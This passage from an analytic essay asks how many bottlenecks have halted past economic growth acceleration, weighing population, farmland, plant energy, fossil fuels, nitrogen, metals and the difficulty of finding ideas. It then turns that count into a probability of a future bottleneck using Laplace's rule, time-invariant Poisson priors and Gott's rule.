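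Some evidence on population partly supports this. In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko re-examined von Foerster's claim with data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He found that population first grew at a roughly constant rate, that growth then gradually sped up, and that population began to follow a curve like von Foerster's only around 1700. If the feedback was strong only from then on, population may still count as a bottleneck, but the exposure shrinks to about one order of magnitude.

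Davidson also discusses a 2020 model by the economist Pietro Peretto in which population plays a smaller part. Research has increasing returns, which would normally make growth accelerate, but the profits attract new firms, and this spreads research effort more thinly and keeps growth constant. There would still be one bottleneck to count, but it would be the entry of new firms, and a new supply of workers would not remove it. Davidson reasonably finds some of the model's implications hard to believe, since the number of firms would have to grow faster than the population, and a ban on new firms would send output to infinity.

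Economists who accept the population story disagree about what made fertility fall. In Charles Jones's model, people have fewer children once they are rich enough, while in Oded Galor and David Weil's, they have fewer once technology improves quickly enough. Population counts as one bottleneck under either model, but only Galor and Weil's clearly supports measuring exposure in orders of magnitude of acceleration. If rising income made fertility fall, it would eventually have fallen even in an economy that grew steadily at 1% a year and never accelerated.

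Erdil and Besiroglu also give some weight to the view that institutions, such as secure property rights, matter more than the number of people. On that view, growth may have levelled off because the leading countries had already made the most important reforms. Whether that is a bottleneck or the end of a one-off improvement is a matter of taste, and I would not want a forecast to depend on it.

Straus, in *Andrew Scott on Baby Busts and Growth Booms*, reports research by the economist Andrew Scott and colleagues which found that lower birth rates have not reduced GDP. NBER's *How Do Falling Birth Rates Affect Economic Growth?* (2026) gives part of the evidence by comparing birth rates with later output per worker across American commuting zones between 1950 and 2020. This is weak evidence against population being a bottleneck. A town with few births can use ideas from everywhere else, so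 comparisons between places reveal little about what would have happened if the whole world had had more people and more researchers.

Given these alternatives, counting population as one certain event is too generous. A forecaster who agrees with Davidson's 75% could count it as three quarters of an event.

### Tests for other candidates

The Black Death killed a large part of Europe's population and world output shrank in the fourteenth century, but growth later recovered and reached new highs, so it was a shock rather than a bottleneck. To tell the two apart, a forecaster can ask how much acceleration the old trend would have produced over the same period. The world economy was about nine times larger in 2019 than in 1960. With Roodman's estimate of 0.55 for the effect of size on growth, it should have been growing more than three times as fast, but it was growing more slowly. A pause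 during which output hardly changes, like the one between 200 and 500, is much weaker evidence of a bottleneck, because the trend implied little acceleration anyway.

It also matters when a limit began to bind, meaning when it began to hold growth back. The biological ceiling on population, like most physical limits, existed from the start but binds only once growth is fast enough. Such a limit counts as a new bottleneck if it first held growth back during the period in question. If it was already binding at the start of the period and growth accelerated anyway, it should not be counted.

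Fear of a limit is poor evidence that it binds. For example, a list of limits drawn up in 1968 could convincingly have included the famine that people expected in the 1960s. A better sign is that the input becomes scarce and its price rises relative to other prices. Labour meets this test, since wages in the leading economies rose along with output per person. The test is not enough on its own, because a brief shortage can also raise a price until new supplies arrive.

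An input counts as a bottleneck here if ordinary investment did not expand it as the economy grew. A shortage of factories does not qualify, because high profits lead people to build more of them. Population does, because extra output did not lead to extra births, and if anything led to fewer. This test is more useful than asking whether any amount of spending could have removed the limit, which would rule out almost everything, perhaps including population. Parents after 1900 could afford more children than they had, and a government might have paid them enough to change their minds.

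By these tests, a bottleneck is a constraint that began to bind during the acceleration, that ordinary investment did not relieve, and that kept the growth rate from rising over a period when it would clearly have risen on the old trend. The fall in fertility qualifies if the semi-endogenous account is right. Because smaller families kept the world from reaching the biological ceiling, that ceiling does not count as a bottleneck. The same tests apply to land, energy, materials and ideas.

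### How strongly an input binds

A pass/fail test is crude because some inputs hold output back much more than others. Economists measure this with the output elasticity, the percentage by which output rises when one input rises by 1% and the others stay the same. If labour has an elasticity of 0.67, 10% more workers produce about 6.6% more output. If land has an elasticity of 0.05, 10% more land adds only about 0.5%.

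Economists can't observe an elasticity directly, so they often use the input's cost share instead, the fraction of total production costs spent on it. In a competitive market the two should be equal. A bakery keeps hiring as long as another baker adds more to sales than the wage, so the wage ends up equal to what the last baker adds. The bakers' cost share is the wage times the number of bakers, divided by the value of all the bread. The elasticity is calculated the same way, but with what the last baker adds in place of the wage, so it comes to the same number.

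In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, growth can accelerate only if the elasticities of the accumulable physical inputs add up to more than about 0.68. If the elasticities of all the inputs add up to 1, the fixed inputs become a bottleneck when their combined elasticity reaches about 0.32. Labour alone exceeds that, but so would seven fixed inputs with an elasticity of 0.05 each. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore had reason to consider land, energy and capital together as well as separately.

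An input's share of costs can understate how much it limits growth. An employer pays for a worker's time, but other firms can later copy the worker's ideas for free. In the model with φ = 3, having 10% more researchers eventually raises the level of technology by about 3%, and most of this benefit may never appear in anyone's wages. Labour's share of costs therefore understates how much people mattered to the acceleration.

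The share can also change. It stays constant only if other inputs can replace the scarce one fairly easily. Economists measure how easily inputs can replace each other with the elasticity of substitution, which is 1 when shares stay constant and lower when replacement is harder. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for capital and labour in the United States. The table shows what happens with an elasticity of 0.5 if one input stays fixed and starts with a share of 5%.

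| Increase in all other inputs | Increase in output if the share stays at 5% | Increase in output if replacement is harder | Share of the fixed input if replacement is harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 8.9-fold | 6.9-fold | 34% |
| 100-fold | 79-fold | 17-fold | 84% |
| 1,000-fold | 708-fold | 19.6-fold | 98% |

When replacement is harder, output cannot rise more than 20-fold, however much the economy invests in everything else. The fixed input passes the threshold of 0.32 by the time the others have grown tenfold, even though it looked unimportant at the start. A low cost share is good evidence that an input is not a bottleneck now, but much weaker evidence that it would not be one in an economy ten or a hundred times larger.

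## Counting the other candidates: land, energy, materials and ideas

The count is one only if no other limit since early farming passes the same tests as population. This is hard to check for limits that were already in force when growth began to speed up, or that an invention removed before they did much damage.

### Farmland

In 1798 Thomas Malthus argued that population, if unchecked, grows exponentially, while food production can at best rise by the same amount each generation. He thought Britain might double its harvest in 25 years but could not believe it would quadruple in 50. Crawford, in *Predictions of resource scarcity have a fundamental flaw*, points out that Malthus gave no argument for this ceiling beyond a failure to imagine anything better. Goff (2025), in *Limits to Growth*, suggests that Malthus may have chosen linear growth to make his point easier to teach, since his conclusion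 follows from any growth in food slower than exponential.

Naudé gives the modern version of the theory, which he takes from Oded Galor, as one equation:

y = A × L^α × X^(1−α) / L

Here y is income per person, A is the level of technology, L is the number of people, X is a fixed amount of land, and α is a number between 0 and 1. If income always falls back to subsistence, the equation can be turned round to give the population that the land supports:

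L = X × (A / y)^(1/(1−α))

Twice as much land supports twice as many people, each as poor as before. Better technology also supports more people, and the effect is more than proportional. If 1−α is 0.2, population can grow by 0.05% a year when technology improves by 0.01% a year, and by 0.5% when technology improves by 0.1%. A fixed amount of land keeps people poor and their numbers small, but population growth can still speed up if technology improves faster.

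There is good evidence that land was scarce in this sense. In *Ensorcelled by þe Devil of Malthus*, DeLong estimates that typical people lived on roughly $2.50 a day between about 3000 BCE and 1500, and describes a world of very slow technological progress and severe resource scarcity. Population also grew far more slowly than human biology allows. Growing at 1% a year, the five million people in Roodman's series for 5000 BCE would have become eight billion in about 740 years, but it took about seven thousand.

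Land did not cause all of that delay. According to the history blog post *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)*, the great falls in population, such as those during the Black Death and the plague in Justinian's time, came from diseases that spread through trade and dense settlement, and were at most somewhat connected to scarce resources. The post also says that world population has risen more or less continuously since farming began and never stalled. This is a little too strong, since Roodman's series has several flat centuries and a fall in the fourteenth. But it is right that population pressure on land was mostly regional, and that there is no single date when the world as a whole ran out of fields.

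Farmland therefore limited output for thousands of years but does not count as a new bottleneck, because it was already scarce in the settled regions when growth was slowest, and growth later sped up anyway. The case for counting it would be stronger if the earliest farmers had plenty of empty land and the shortage developed later. That probably happened in many places, but nobody can say when the shortage began to matter for the world as a whole.

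The shortage eased because European settlers took over land in the Americas, coal replaced firewood, and farmers learned to get more from each field. Crawford reports that cereal yields have doubled since 1972, so farmers could feed a growing population with less than 10% more land.

### Energy from plants and muscle

Before people burned coal in large amounts, almost all their heat and power came from plants. Wood heated homes and smelted iron, fodder fed horses and oxen, and food fed human workers. The historian E. A. Wrigley called this an organic economy. Its energy supply depended on how much land grew plants, which capture well under 1% of the sunlight that reaches them. Land that grew wood for an ironworks' charcoal could not also grow wheat.

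Wrigley used England to show how coal changed this. Coal supplied about a tenth of the energy used in England and Wales in the 1560s, about half by 1700 and more than nine tenths by the 1850s. He calculated that replacing the coal with sustainably harvested firewood would have required woodland equal to about a third of the country's area in 1800 and one and a half times its area by 1850.

This establishes that a ceiling existed, but not that any society had reached it. The best-known evidence that some did comes from the historian Ian Morris, who gave societies a combined score for energy use, the size of their largest city, information technology and the capacity to make war. Rome in the first century and Song China around 1100 both peaked at about 43 points and then declined. People in both societies used about 30,000 kilocalories a day each in food, fuel and fodder, while Americans in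 2000 used more than seven times as much. Morris concluded that agrarian societies had a hard ceiling that only fossil fuels let anyone break through.

Rome and Song China, a thousand years apart, stopped at strikingly similar levels. But these are only two cases, and Morris had to build the ancient energy figures from scattered clues. Both societies also had other troubles. Epidemics and invasions hit Rome, and the Song lost northern China to invaders in 1127 and the rest to the Mongols in the 1270s. Song ironworkers had also begun to burn coal, so their economy did not get all its energy from plants when it stopped growing.

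The world data loosely fit Morris's account, since the flat centuries in Roodman's series came after the Roman and Song peaks. But Roodman's estimate of how size affects growth implies that the growth rate should only have doubled between the years 1 and 1500, and the rate was so small that a doubling is well within the error of the data.

Energy from plants is still the strongest candidate after population. It plausibly began to limit growth during the acceleration, when the largest economies came close to using all the energy their land could supply. More investment of the usual kind, in fields, woods and horses, could not have raised this limit because all of these needed land. However, there is no clear evidence that the world economy would have sped up without it.

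### Coal and oil

Coal soon became a worry too. In *The Coal Question* (1865), the economist William Stanley Jevons compared the depth of Britain's mines and the cost of digging with the growth of its population and industry. He concluded that Britain could not long continue its rate of progress. He considered and rejected other fuels, imports and more efficient engines as solutions. He argued that more efficient engines would make coal power cheaper and so increase total coal use.

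Jevons was partly right about Britain, which lost its lead over other industrial countries. He was wrong about the wider economy because oil turned out to be an even larger source of energy than coal. Crawford notes that British coal never ran out, and that world production of fossil fuels has risen since Jevons's time, with only a few small dips, to a record high.

Forecasts of the end of oil began almost as soon as the industry did. In 1885 the state geologist of Pennsylvania told young men they would live to see the oil run out. The steel magnate Andrew Carnegie and a partner dug a pool for 100,000 barrels, planning to sell the oil when the wells ran dry, and gave up after many thousands had leaked or evaporated. In 1909 the United States Geological Survey predicted that American production would reach zero by about 1935, and repeated this forecast for almost twenty years. American production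 reached a record of 4.8 billion barrels in 2024.

Crawford attributes these failures to how people measured supply. Proven reserves include only deposits that companies have found and can profitably exploit with current technology at current prices. When a shortage threatens, the price rises, so poorer deposits become worth using and companies search for new ones. Reserves are therefore more like a shop's current stock than the total amount that could ever be supplied.

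Oil looks most like a bottleneck in the 1970s. Its price roughly quadrupled in 1973 and 1974, when Arab producers cut their exports, and world growth slowed in that decade. But the price collapsed in 1986, and growth was slower still over the 1980s and 1990s. If expensive oil had kept growth from rising, cheap oil should have let it rise again. The shock probably did some damage, but it does not explain why the long acceleration ended.

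### Nitrogen for crops

Nitrogen is the hardest case to classify. Crops need it in a form they can absorb, and farmers traditionally supplied it with manure and by growing plants such as clover. In the nineteenth century they also relied on natural deposits, first of seabird droppings and then of nitrate from Chile. In 1898 the chemist William Crookes warned the British Association for the Advancement of Science that demand for wheat would exceed supply in about thirty years, and that the Chilean deposits would not last. He called on chemists to make fertiliser from the nitrogen in the air.

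They did so quickly. Fritz Haber combined nitrogen with hydrogen in his laboratory in 1909, and Carl Bosch turned the reaction into an industrial process for the chemical company BASF, which opened the first factory to use it in 1913. Nearly half the people alive today eat food that depends on this process.

A shortage of nitrogen had kept harvests small since farming began, so it was a constraint in a weak sense. But it did not interrupt the acceleration. World growth kept rising for half a century after 1913, and the famine that Crookes feared did not come.

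The harder question is whether research counts as ordinary investment. BASF spent heavily on the process because it expected to profit, much as a company builds a factory when demand is high. By that standard, nitrogen was not a bottleneck. But money could not guarantee a discovery. If the chemistry had been impossible, or had taken another fifty years, nitrogen might now be counted alongside population. A forecaster who wants to know how often the economy meets serious obstacles, including those it overcomes, has some reason to include nitrogen.

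Someone who was right about one shortage could be wrong about the next. Crawford recounts that Bosch later spent enormous sums of his company's money on making petrol from coal, because he expected oil to run short. It didn't, and the investment mostly helped Germany keep fighting in the Second World War.

### Metals and the limits to growth

Copper shows how a resource can get much scarcer in the ground without holding back the economy. In 1924 the geologist Ira Joralemon predicted that the world's supply would last barely twenty years and that a civilisation built on electric power would then decline. Miners did use up the best ore. The ore they mined contained 12% copper or more in the eighteenth century and less than 1% by the end of the twentieth, and a tonne of copper now takes 16 times as much rock as it did in 1900. But the industry has become about 16 times more efficient at extraction,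 so the price has stayed roughly flat.

In 1980 the economist Julian Simon challenged the biologist Paul Ehrlich to bet on the prices of any raw materials he expected to become scarce. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, $200 worth of each. If the combined price, adjusted for inflation, was higher in 1990, Simon would pay the difference, and if it was lower, Ehrlich would. World population grew by about 800 million over the decade, but the price fell by more than half, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

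The result depended a lot on the choice of decade, because metals were unusually expensive in 1980. The economists Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski later checked every ten-year period between 1900 and 2007 and found that Ehrlich would have won about 61% of the time. Simon's win is therefore poor evidence that metals always get cheaper. But a win for Ehrlich would not have shown that metals were a bottleneck either, because metal prices swing widely between decades, and the world spends so little on metals that even doubling the price would hardly slow total output.

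*The Limits to Growth* (1972) described a computer model of population, industry, farming, resources and pollution, built by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They ran it under dozens of assumptions, and in most runs the economy and population grew exponentially and then collapsed. If the researchers doubled the resources, pollution caused the collapse, and if they reduced pollution, farmland ran out. The simulated world stayed stable only when population and industry both stopped growing and pollution and waste were strictly controlled.

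Crawford objects that the model had no term for continuing technological progress, although economists had used one since the 1950s. The researchers allowed for better technology only as a single change, such as a one-off improvement in farm yields. This is a serious flaw in a model of growth, because copper producers and farmers both escaped their limits through improvements that kept accumulating. The researchers also expected a desperate land shortage before 2000 if population growth and the land needed per person did not change. They thought world population was unlikely to rise much above eight billion without more deaths from hunger or pollution. Population passed eight billion in 2022, with a death rate about 40% lower than in 1972.

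The central forecast, a collapse sometime in the twenty-first century, could still come true. In 2020 Gaya Herrington compared the model with recent data and found that some of its scenarios had tracked the world fairly closely. A commenter on the forum post *the case for green growth skepticism and gdp agnosticism* complained that this work did not address criticism of the original model. The match is also weak evidence because most of the scenarios look much alike until about 2020. The model adds nothing to a count of past bottlenecks, since even its supporters place the limit in the future.

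### The rising cost of ideas

New ideas can become scarce, just as natural resources can. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, compares productivity growth in the United States with research effort. It measures that effort as an effective number of researchers, which is research spending divided by the wage of a skilled worker. This number has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth per effective researcher has fallen by a factor of 41.

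These figures imply that productivity was growing at 23/41, or about 56%, of its earlier rate, despite 23 times the research effort. Research productivity halved about every 13 years, so the country had to double its research effort that often to keep growth steady. The same pattern appeared in particular industries. For decades chipmakers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but by the 2010s this took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

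Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note on how fast robot factories might multiply, compares fields using these results. For the whole economy, it uses the familiar figure of about three doublings of research for each doubling of productivity. The figure is only 0.2 doublings for computer chips and between 2 and 10 for different farm products. Chips needed many more researchers because their performance doubled so many times, whereas even a small improvement in crop yields can take a lot of research from the start.

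This counts as a separate bottleneck only if it would have stopped the acceleration on its own. In the earlier example of the feedback loop, each doubling of technology eventually supported 32 times as many people. Ideas alone would therefore have stopped the acceleration only if each doubling of technology had needed more than five doublings of research, a 32-fold increase. The figure for the whole economy is well below five, but the range for farm products extends above it.

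The farm figures are only weak evidence that growth in early, mostly agricultural societies was slow because good ideas about farming were hard to find. The figures come from modern laboratories working on crops that breeders had already improved for generations, while the first farmers had yet to discover the plough and crop rotation.

Ideas seem to have become harder to find throughout the acceleration, but this did not keep growth from speeding up until population stopped responding to output. Counting the growing difficulty of finding ideas as a separate limit would therefore count the same event twice.

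### Whether resources ever capped growth

The robot factories in Forethought's note would need huge amounts of metal and energy. The note calls a shortage of these possible but unlikely. It argues that resource shortages have never capped economic growth, because people have always found more efficient methods, substitutes or better ways to mine.

A reader replied that people had spent most of history at the Malthusian limit, and that growth would probably have been much faster with unlimited good land. The reader added that the claim might only be that resources had never put a hard cap on output, but that this would be true of anything, since output is still growing.

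The first point is correct, so the claim is false in its plain sense. For thousands of years, a shortage of land held growth far below what human biology would have allowed. But this doesn't make land a bottleneck in the sense used here, because the growth rate rose anyway. Part of the disagreement is over the word "capped", which can mean that an economy's growth rate is limited or that its growth can no longer accelerate.

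The second, more damaging point is that a statement that holds for every growing economy cannot help anyone tell a safe input from a dangerous one. In 1900, someone could have said with equal confidence that a lack of people had never capped growth. World output had grown for thousands of years and its growth was still accelerating, but the feedback between output and population had already begun to fail in the richest countries.

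One co-author then made the narrower claim that, for at least the past few hundred years, society has spent only a minority of its output on obtaining raw materials. A hard cap would draw all spending towards the scarce input, since nothing else could raise output. This spending pattern is much better evidence than the absence of a cap, and it supports leaving coal, oil and metals out of the count. But it covers only the industrial part of the record, and cost shares can change.

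The author also argued that sceptics should explain why a limit would appear during explosive growth and not before, since an economy that grows faster because it has more workers and machines can use some of them to gather resources. The reader agreed that a resource bottleneck in the next tenfold increase in output would be surprising, because many such increases had passed without one, but wanted the argument put in numbers.

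Time is one possible answer to the author's challenge. Another reader pointed out that a new mine typically takes more than a decade to get from exploration to a finished feasibility study, then almost two years for planning and permits and 2.6 years for construction. The author asked how much of this was red tape, and how much faster the work could go if robots did it day and night at ten times the expense. Neither question has a historical answer, because nobody has tried to expand mining at that speed.

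Fifteen years passed between Crookes's warning about nitrogen and the first synthetic ammonia factory. An economy growing by 3% a year becomes about 1.6 times larger in that time, so older supplies could meet demand in the meantime. At 30% a year, it would become 51 times larger. The record therefore supports the claim that investment and invention can outrun scarcity at the growth rates of the past two centuries, but it is much weaker evidence that they could do so if growth were ten times as fast.

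### Remembered alarms and forgotten limits

People remember the limits that somebody feared in print. Jevons, Crookes, Joralemon and *The Limits to Growth* all gave warnings with dates in them, in books or speeches, so later writers can compare the forecasts with the outcome. The long list of false alarms that results can make worries about limits seem always wrong. Crawford, who founded an institute that promotes technological progress, has an obvious reason to choose such cases, though he also mentions real losses, such as silphium, a plant that the Romans apparently used up.

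The list also mixes mistaken warnings with correct ones. The geologists who predicted the end of American oil underestimated how much there was. Crookes was right that the existing sources of nitrogen could not feed a much larger population, and he named the remedy. His speech can look like another failed prophecy because chemists developed that remedy in time. A forecaster who counts both as false alarms will underestimate how often the economy has depended on a discovery that might have come late.

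By contrast, people did not recognise limits that lasted for thousands of years while they were in force. No Roman wrote a book predicting a shortage of plant energy, because there had never been any other kind. Incomes close to subsistence seemed normal. Historians could recognise the constraint only after coal had removed it and given them something to compare it with. Other such constraints may still be in force, and nobody can count them yet.

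Both biases lower the count, the first by making serious obstacles look harmless and the second by hiding them. But hindsight can also raise it, because almost every invention looks like an escape from some limit. Naudé argues that the Industrial Revolution required at least six difficult conditions, including a large population, enough knowledge and the demographic transition. In his account, the transition helped growth to take off because children in smaller families were better educated. Yet it is also the one clear bottleneck in this record. If every missing condition counts as a limit, the total depends mainly on how finely a historian divides up the past.

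### Three ways to count

Under the strict definition, a constraint must pass every test. Only population does, and only if the usual explanation of why growth levelled off is correct.

Under the middle definition, a constraint counts if it plausibly kept growth from speeding up, even if the data are too poor to show it. This adds energy from plants and muscle. Farmland and nitrogen still don't count, because both were already scarce when growth was slowest.

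Five candidates meet the loose definition, which includes any constraint that held output down for generations, whenever it began and whatever removed it. The five are not independent. Farmland, plant energy and nitrogen all limited how much people could get from a field, and the difficulty of finding ideas mattered most once population stopped responding to output. Merging the overlapping cases brings the total back to two. The loose count is also a poor basis for estimating the rate of new bottlenecks, because it includes some that were there from the beginning. One or two is therefore the most defensible range, although the table shows all five separately.

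| Constraint | When it held output back | What eased it | Strict | Middle | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmland | Early farming to the nineteenth century | New land, coal, higher yields | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Energy from plants and muscle | Perhaps Roman times to the eighteenth century | Coal | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Coal and oil | Briefly in the 1970s | New deposits, other fuels | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nitrogen for crops | Early farming to the early twentieth century | Natural deposits, then the Haber-Bosch process | 0 | 0 | 1 |
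| Metals | No clear period | Better extraction, substitutes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Difficulty of finding ideas | Throughout | More researchers | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Population no longer rising with output | Since the twentieth century | Nothing so far | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | | | **1** | **2** | **5** |

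## Turning the count into a probability

One bottleneck in 1.5 orders of magnitude of acceleration is an average of two thirds of a bottleneck per order of magnitude. If that were the true rate and bottlenecks arrived at random, the chance of at least one in the next order of magnitude would be 1 − e^(−0.67), or 49%. But nobody knows the true rate. This record would be only somewhat unlikely if the rate were one bottleneck per ten orders of magnitude, or if it were two per order. Erdil and Besiroglu's 40% comes from a formula that averages over the possible rates. Other versions of the formula give as much as 64%.

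### Laplace's rule

The formula descends from a rule that Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in the eighteenth century. If an event has happened S times in n trials, Laplace's rule puts the chance that it happens in the next trial at

(S + 1) / (n + 2)

The rule of succession assumes that the trials are independent and that, before any of them takes place, every value of the underlying probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely (Zabell 1989, *The Rule of Succession*). Laplace's own example was the sunrise. He put the start of recorded history 5,000 years back, or 1,826,213 days, and concluded that the odds were 1,826,214 to one that the sun would rise the next day.

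The rule works as if one extra success and one extra failure had happened before the record began, so an event that has never happened still gets a probability above zero.

Sunrises come once a day, which makes the trials easy to count, but acceleration has no natural unit. Suppose a forecaster treats each half order of magnitude as a trial. The record then has three trials with one bottleneck, and the next order of magnitude contains two more trials. The chance of no bottleneck in the first of these is 1 − 2/5, or 3/5. If none appears, the record becomes one bottleneck in four trials, and the chance of none in the second is 1 − 2/6, or 2/3. The chance of none in either is 3/5 × 2/3, or 2/5, so the chance of at least one bottleneck is 60%. With trials of a tenth of an order of magnitude, the record has 15 trials, the forecast covers ten, and the chance is 63%. It approaches 64% as the trials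 get smaller.

The difference is small here, but it can be larger. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine two seismologists in a region that has had no earthquake for a decade. One treats the decade as a single trial and finds a 33% chance of an earthquake in the next decade. The other treats it as ten one-year trials and finds 48%. They disagree because, before looking at the record, the first gave a decade without earthquakes a chance of 1/2 and the second gave it 1/11.

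### The time-invariant rule

Sevilla and Erdil solved this by not using trials. They wrote about events in time, but the same algebra applies to bottlenecks over a distance of acceleration.

Suppose that bottlenecks arrive at random, at a constant average rate of λ per order of magnitude. The number that appear over an acceleration of T orders then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of random events:

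P(S bottlenecks) = (λT)^S × e^(−λT) / S!

The chance of no bottleneck over a further t orders is e^(−λt).

The forecaster also needs a prior, or how plausible each value of λ seemed before the evidence came in. Sevilla and Erdil wanted a prior that stays the same when the units change, such as from years to months. Only a prior proportional to 1/λ does this. It gives a rate between 0.01 and 0.1 the same weight as one between 0.1 and 1, or between 1 and 10.

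Bayes' theorem then says to multiply the prior by the probability of the record. Leaving out constants, this gives

(1/λ) × λ^S × e^(−λT) = λ^(S−1) × e^(−λT)

This has the shape of a Gamma distribution with an average rate of S/T. For one bottleneck in 1.5 orders of magnitude, the average is 1/1.5, or about 0.67 per order of magnitude, but the distribution also gives some probability to much lower and much higher rates.

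The last step is to average the chance of no bottleneck, e^(−λt), over all these rates:

P(no bottleneck) = T^S / Γ(S) × ∫ λ^(S−1) × e^(−λ(T+t)) dλ = (1 + t/T)^(−S)

Here Γ(S) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The answer depends only on the ratio of t to T, so it no longer matters how we divide up the record.

Other priors lead to the same formula with a different exponent, usually written k:

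P(no bottleneck) = (1 + t/T)^(−k)

If the prior is proportional to λ^(a−1), then k = S + a, so a acts as virtual successes added to the real ones. The 1/λ prior has a = 0. A flat prior, which weights all rates equally, has a = 1 and gives the same answer as Laplace's rule with ever smaller trials.

All these priors give forecasts that depend only on t/T. Changing the units only multiplies the prior by a constant, which doesn't affect the forecasts because a prior of this kind has no fixed total. Sevilla and Erdil's condition is therefore stricter than the problem requires. Independence from units is a good reason to use a formula of this shape, but it doesn't determine the value of k.

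### Three rules for k

Sevilla and Erdil recommend a different exponent for each of three kinds of record.

| Record | k |
|---|---|
| No events | 1 |
| S events in a period fixed in advance | S + 1 |
| S events in a period that starts with the first known event | S |

The formula includes a virtual success because the 1/λ prior fails when no events have occurred. Rates close to zero then get infinitely more weight than all others, so the formula puts the chance of an event at zero. Adding one virtual success fixes this and agrees with the limit of Laplace's rule. Sevilla and Erdil add it to every record, because otherwise a history with one event would lead to the same forecast as a history with none.

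They subtract one event from the count when the period starts with an event. Their example is a forecaster who wants a base rate for pandemics that kill more than 3% of humanity and starts counting from the earliest on a list, the Antonine Plague of the second century. A period chosen this way contains at least one pandemic whatever the true rate is, so the first one is not evidence about the rate.

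Sevilla and Erdil's own worked example does not quite follow these rules. Chile had three earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more in about twelve years, counting from the first of them to 2022. The recommended exponent is 3, which gives a 77% chance of another within 7.5 years. The example instead uses the 1/λ prior without a virtual success, which makes the exponent 2 and the chance 62%. The choice matters most when the record is very short. With 14 earthquakes since 1906, the two methods give 58% and 56%.

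### The published figure

Erdil and Besiroglu put T = 1.5 and t = 1 into the formula:

1 − 1/(1 + 1/1.5) = 1 − 0.6 = 40%

This is the formula with k = 1. They cite the time-invariant rule but do not say how they counted population. If it is one event in a period fixed in advance, the recommended exponent is 2, and the chance is much higher:

1 − 1/(1 + 1/1.5)² = 1 − 0.36 = 64%

Sevilla and Erdil also recommend an exponent of 1 for a record with no events. By their rules, a forecaster who thinks the end of population growth was not a bottleneck, and that acceleration ran its course, would still get 40%.

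The statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a general method for choosing priors that gives an answer in between. For random events counted over a fixed period, the prior is proportional to 1/√λ, which amounts to adding half a virtual success. With one bottleneck, k is then 1.5 and the chance is 54%.

| Prior weight on a rate of λ | Virtual successes | Chance with one past bottleneck | Chance with two |
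|---|---|---|---|
| 1/λ | 0 | 40% | 64% |
| 1/√λ | 0.5 | 54% | 72% |
| Equal for all rates | 1 | 64% | 78% |

The last column also counts the limited supply of energy from plants and muscle as a bottleneck. Adding this second bottleneck raises the forecast by about as much as adding a virtual success to the prior, so the choice of prior matters about as much as the historical argument over what to count.

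### A record that ends with the bottleneck

The growth record starts among early farmers and ends when growth stopped accelerating, which is when the bottleneck arrived. It fits neither of Sevilla and Erdil's descriptions of a period with events in it, because it does not start with a bottleneck and nobody fixed its length in advance.

Leaving population out, on the grounds that a record ending with a bottleneck is bound to contain one, and then adding a virtual success gives k = 1, but this is hard to defend. Although a bottleneck was bound to come eventually, how far growth got before then is evidence about the rate. If bottlenecks were very common, one would probably have stopped the acceleration sooner.

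The case for k = 2 relies on the likelihood principle, which holds that only the probability of the observed data should affect what we infer from them. *Frequentist and Bayesian Confidence Intervals* illustrates it with two experiments that both record four events in the same length of time. One physicist had decided beforehand how long to watch, while the other had decided to stop at the fourth event. The probability of the data varies with the rate in the same way in both experiments, so by this principle both physicists should draw the same conclusion. Likewise, one bottleneck in 1.5 orders of magnitude should support the same conclusion whether the length of the period or the number of bottlenecks was fixed in advance. *Robust Bayesianism and Likelihoodism* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion for people who use a range of priors at once.

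Someone who would use k = 2 for a fixed period should therefore use it here too. But this is only a reason to treat the two kinds of record the same way, not a reason to include a virtual success in either.

Without one, population counts in full, the prior is 1/λ, and k is 1. *Notes on the Theory of Statistical Symbol Recognition* (2026) applies this prior to waiting times and finds an exponent equal to the number of completed waits. It adds that many statisticians would prefer this result in practice because it seems more objective. The growth record contains one completed wait, which spans 1.5 orders of magnitude.

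Jeffreys's method also leads to k = 1 if the record ends with the event. Sun and Berger (2008), in *Objective Bayesian analysis under sequential experimentation*, show that the method's prior depends on the stopping rule. It is the usual prior multiplied by the square root of the expected number of observations. If an experimenter stops at the first success and each trial succeeds with probability p, the expected number is 1/p, so the prior for rare events changes from 1/√p to 1/p, which corresponds to 1/λ. The method therefore gives 54% for a fixed period and 40% for one that ends at the first bottleneck. Anyone who accepts the likelihood principle will see this difference as a defect, because the data are the same in both cases.

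There is also a more practical argument for k = 1. Imagine a large number of worlds, each with its own constant rate of bottlenecks. In every world, an observer measures how far growth accelerates before the first bottleneck and then predicts whether the next will come within two thirds of that distance, since 1 is two thirds of 1.5. The chance that it does not is

∫ λe^(−λT) × e^(−2λT/3) dT = 1 / (1 + 2/3) = 60%

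The rate cancels out, so the next bottleneck comes within that distance in 40% of the worlds, whether bottlenecks are common or rare. *On predictive probability matching priors* (2008) describes the general result that a prior of this type makes predicted probabilities match actual frequencies exactly. Observers who used k = 2 would predict a 64% chance every time, but the bottleneck would come within that distance only 40% of the time.

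This is the best reason to prefer the published figure to 64%, but it assumes that the record would have continued until a bottleneck appeared. If growth were still accelerating today, economists would have had to end the record at the present and count no bottlenecks. The actual record is therefore a mixture of the two kinds of period, and Jeffreys's method would give a value between 40% and 54%. If bottlenecks arrive at a constant rate and population is the only one so far, that range is easier to defend than 64%.

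### Gott's rule and the virtual success

The formula with k = 1 is better known as a way to predict how long things last. In 1993 the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott argued that if something has lasted for a time T, the chance that it lasts at least a further t is 1/(1 + t/T). He assumed that people usually come across a thing at no special moment, so they are equally likely to see it at any point in its life. For example, there is a 50% chance that they see it in the first half of its life, in which case it will last at least as long again. Sevilla and Erdil note that adding a virtual success has the same effect as Gott's assumption.

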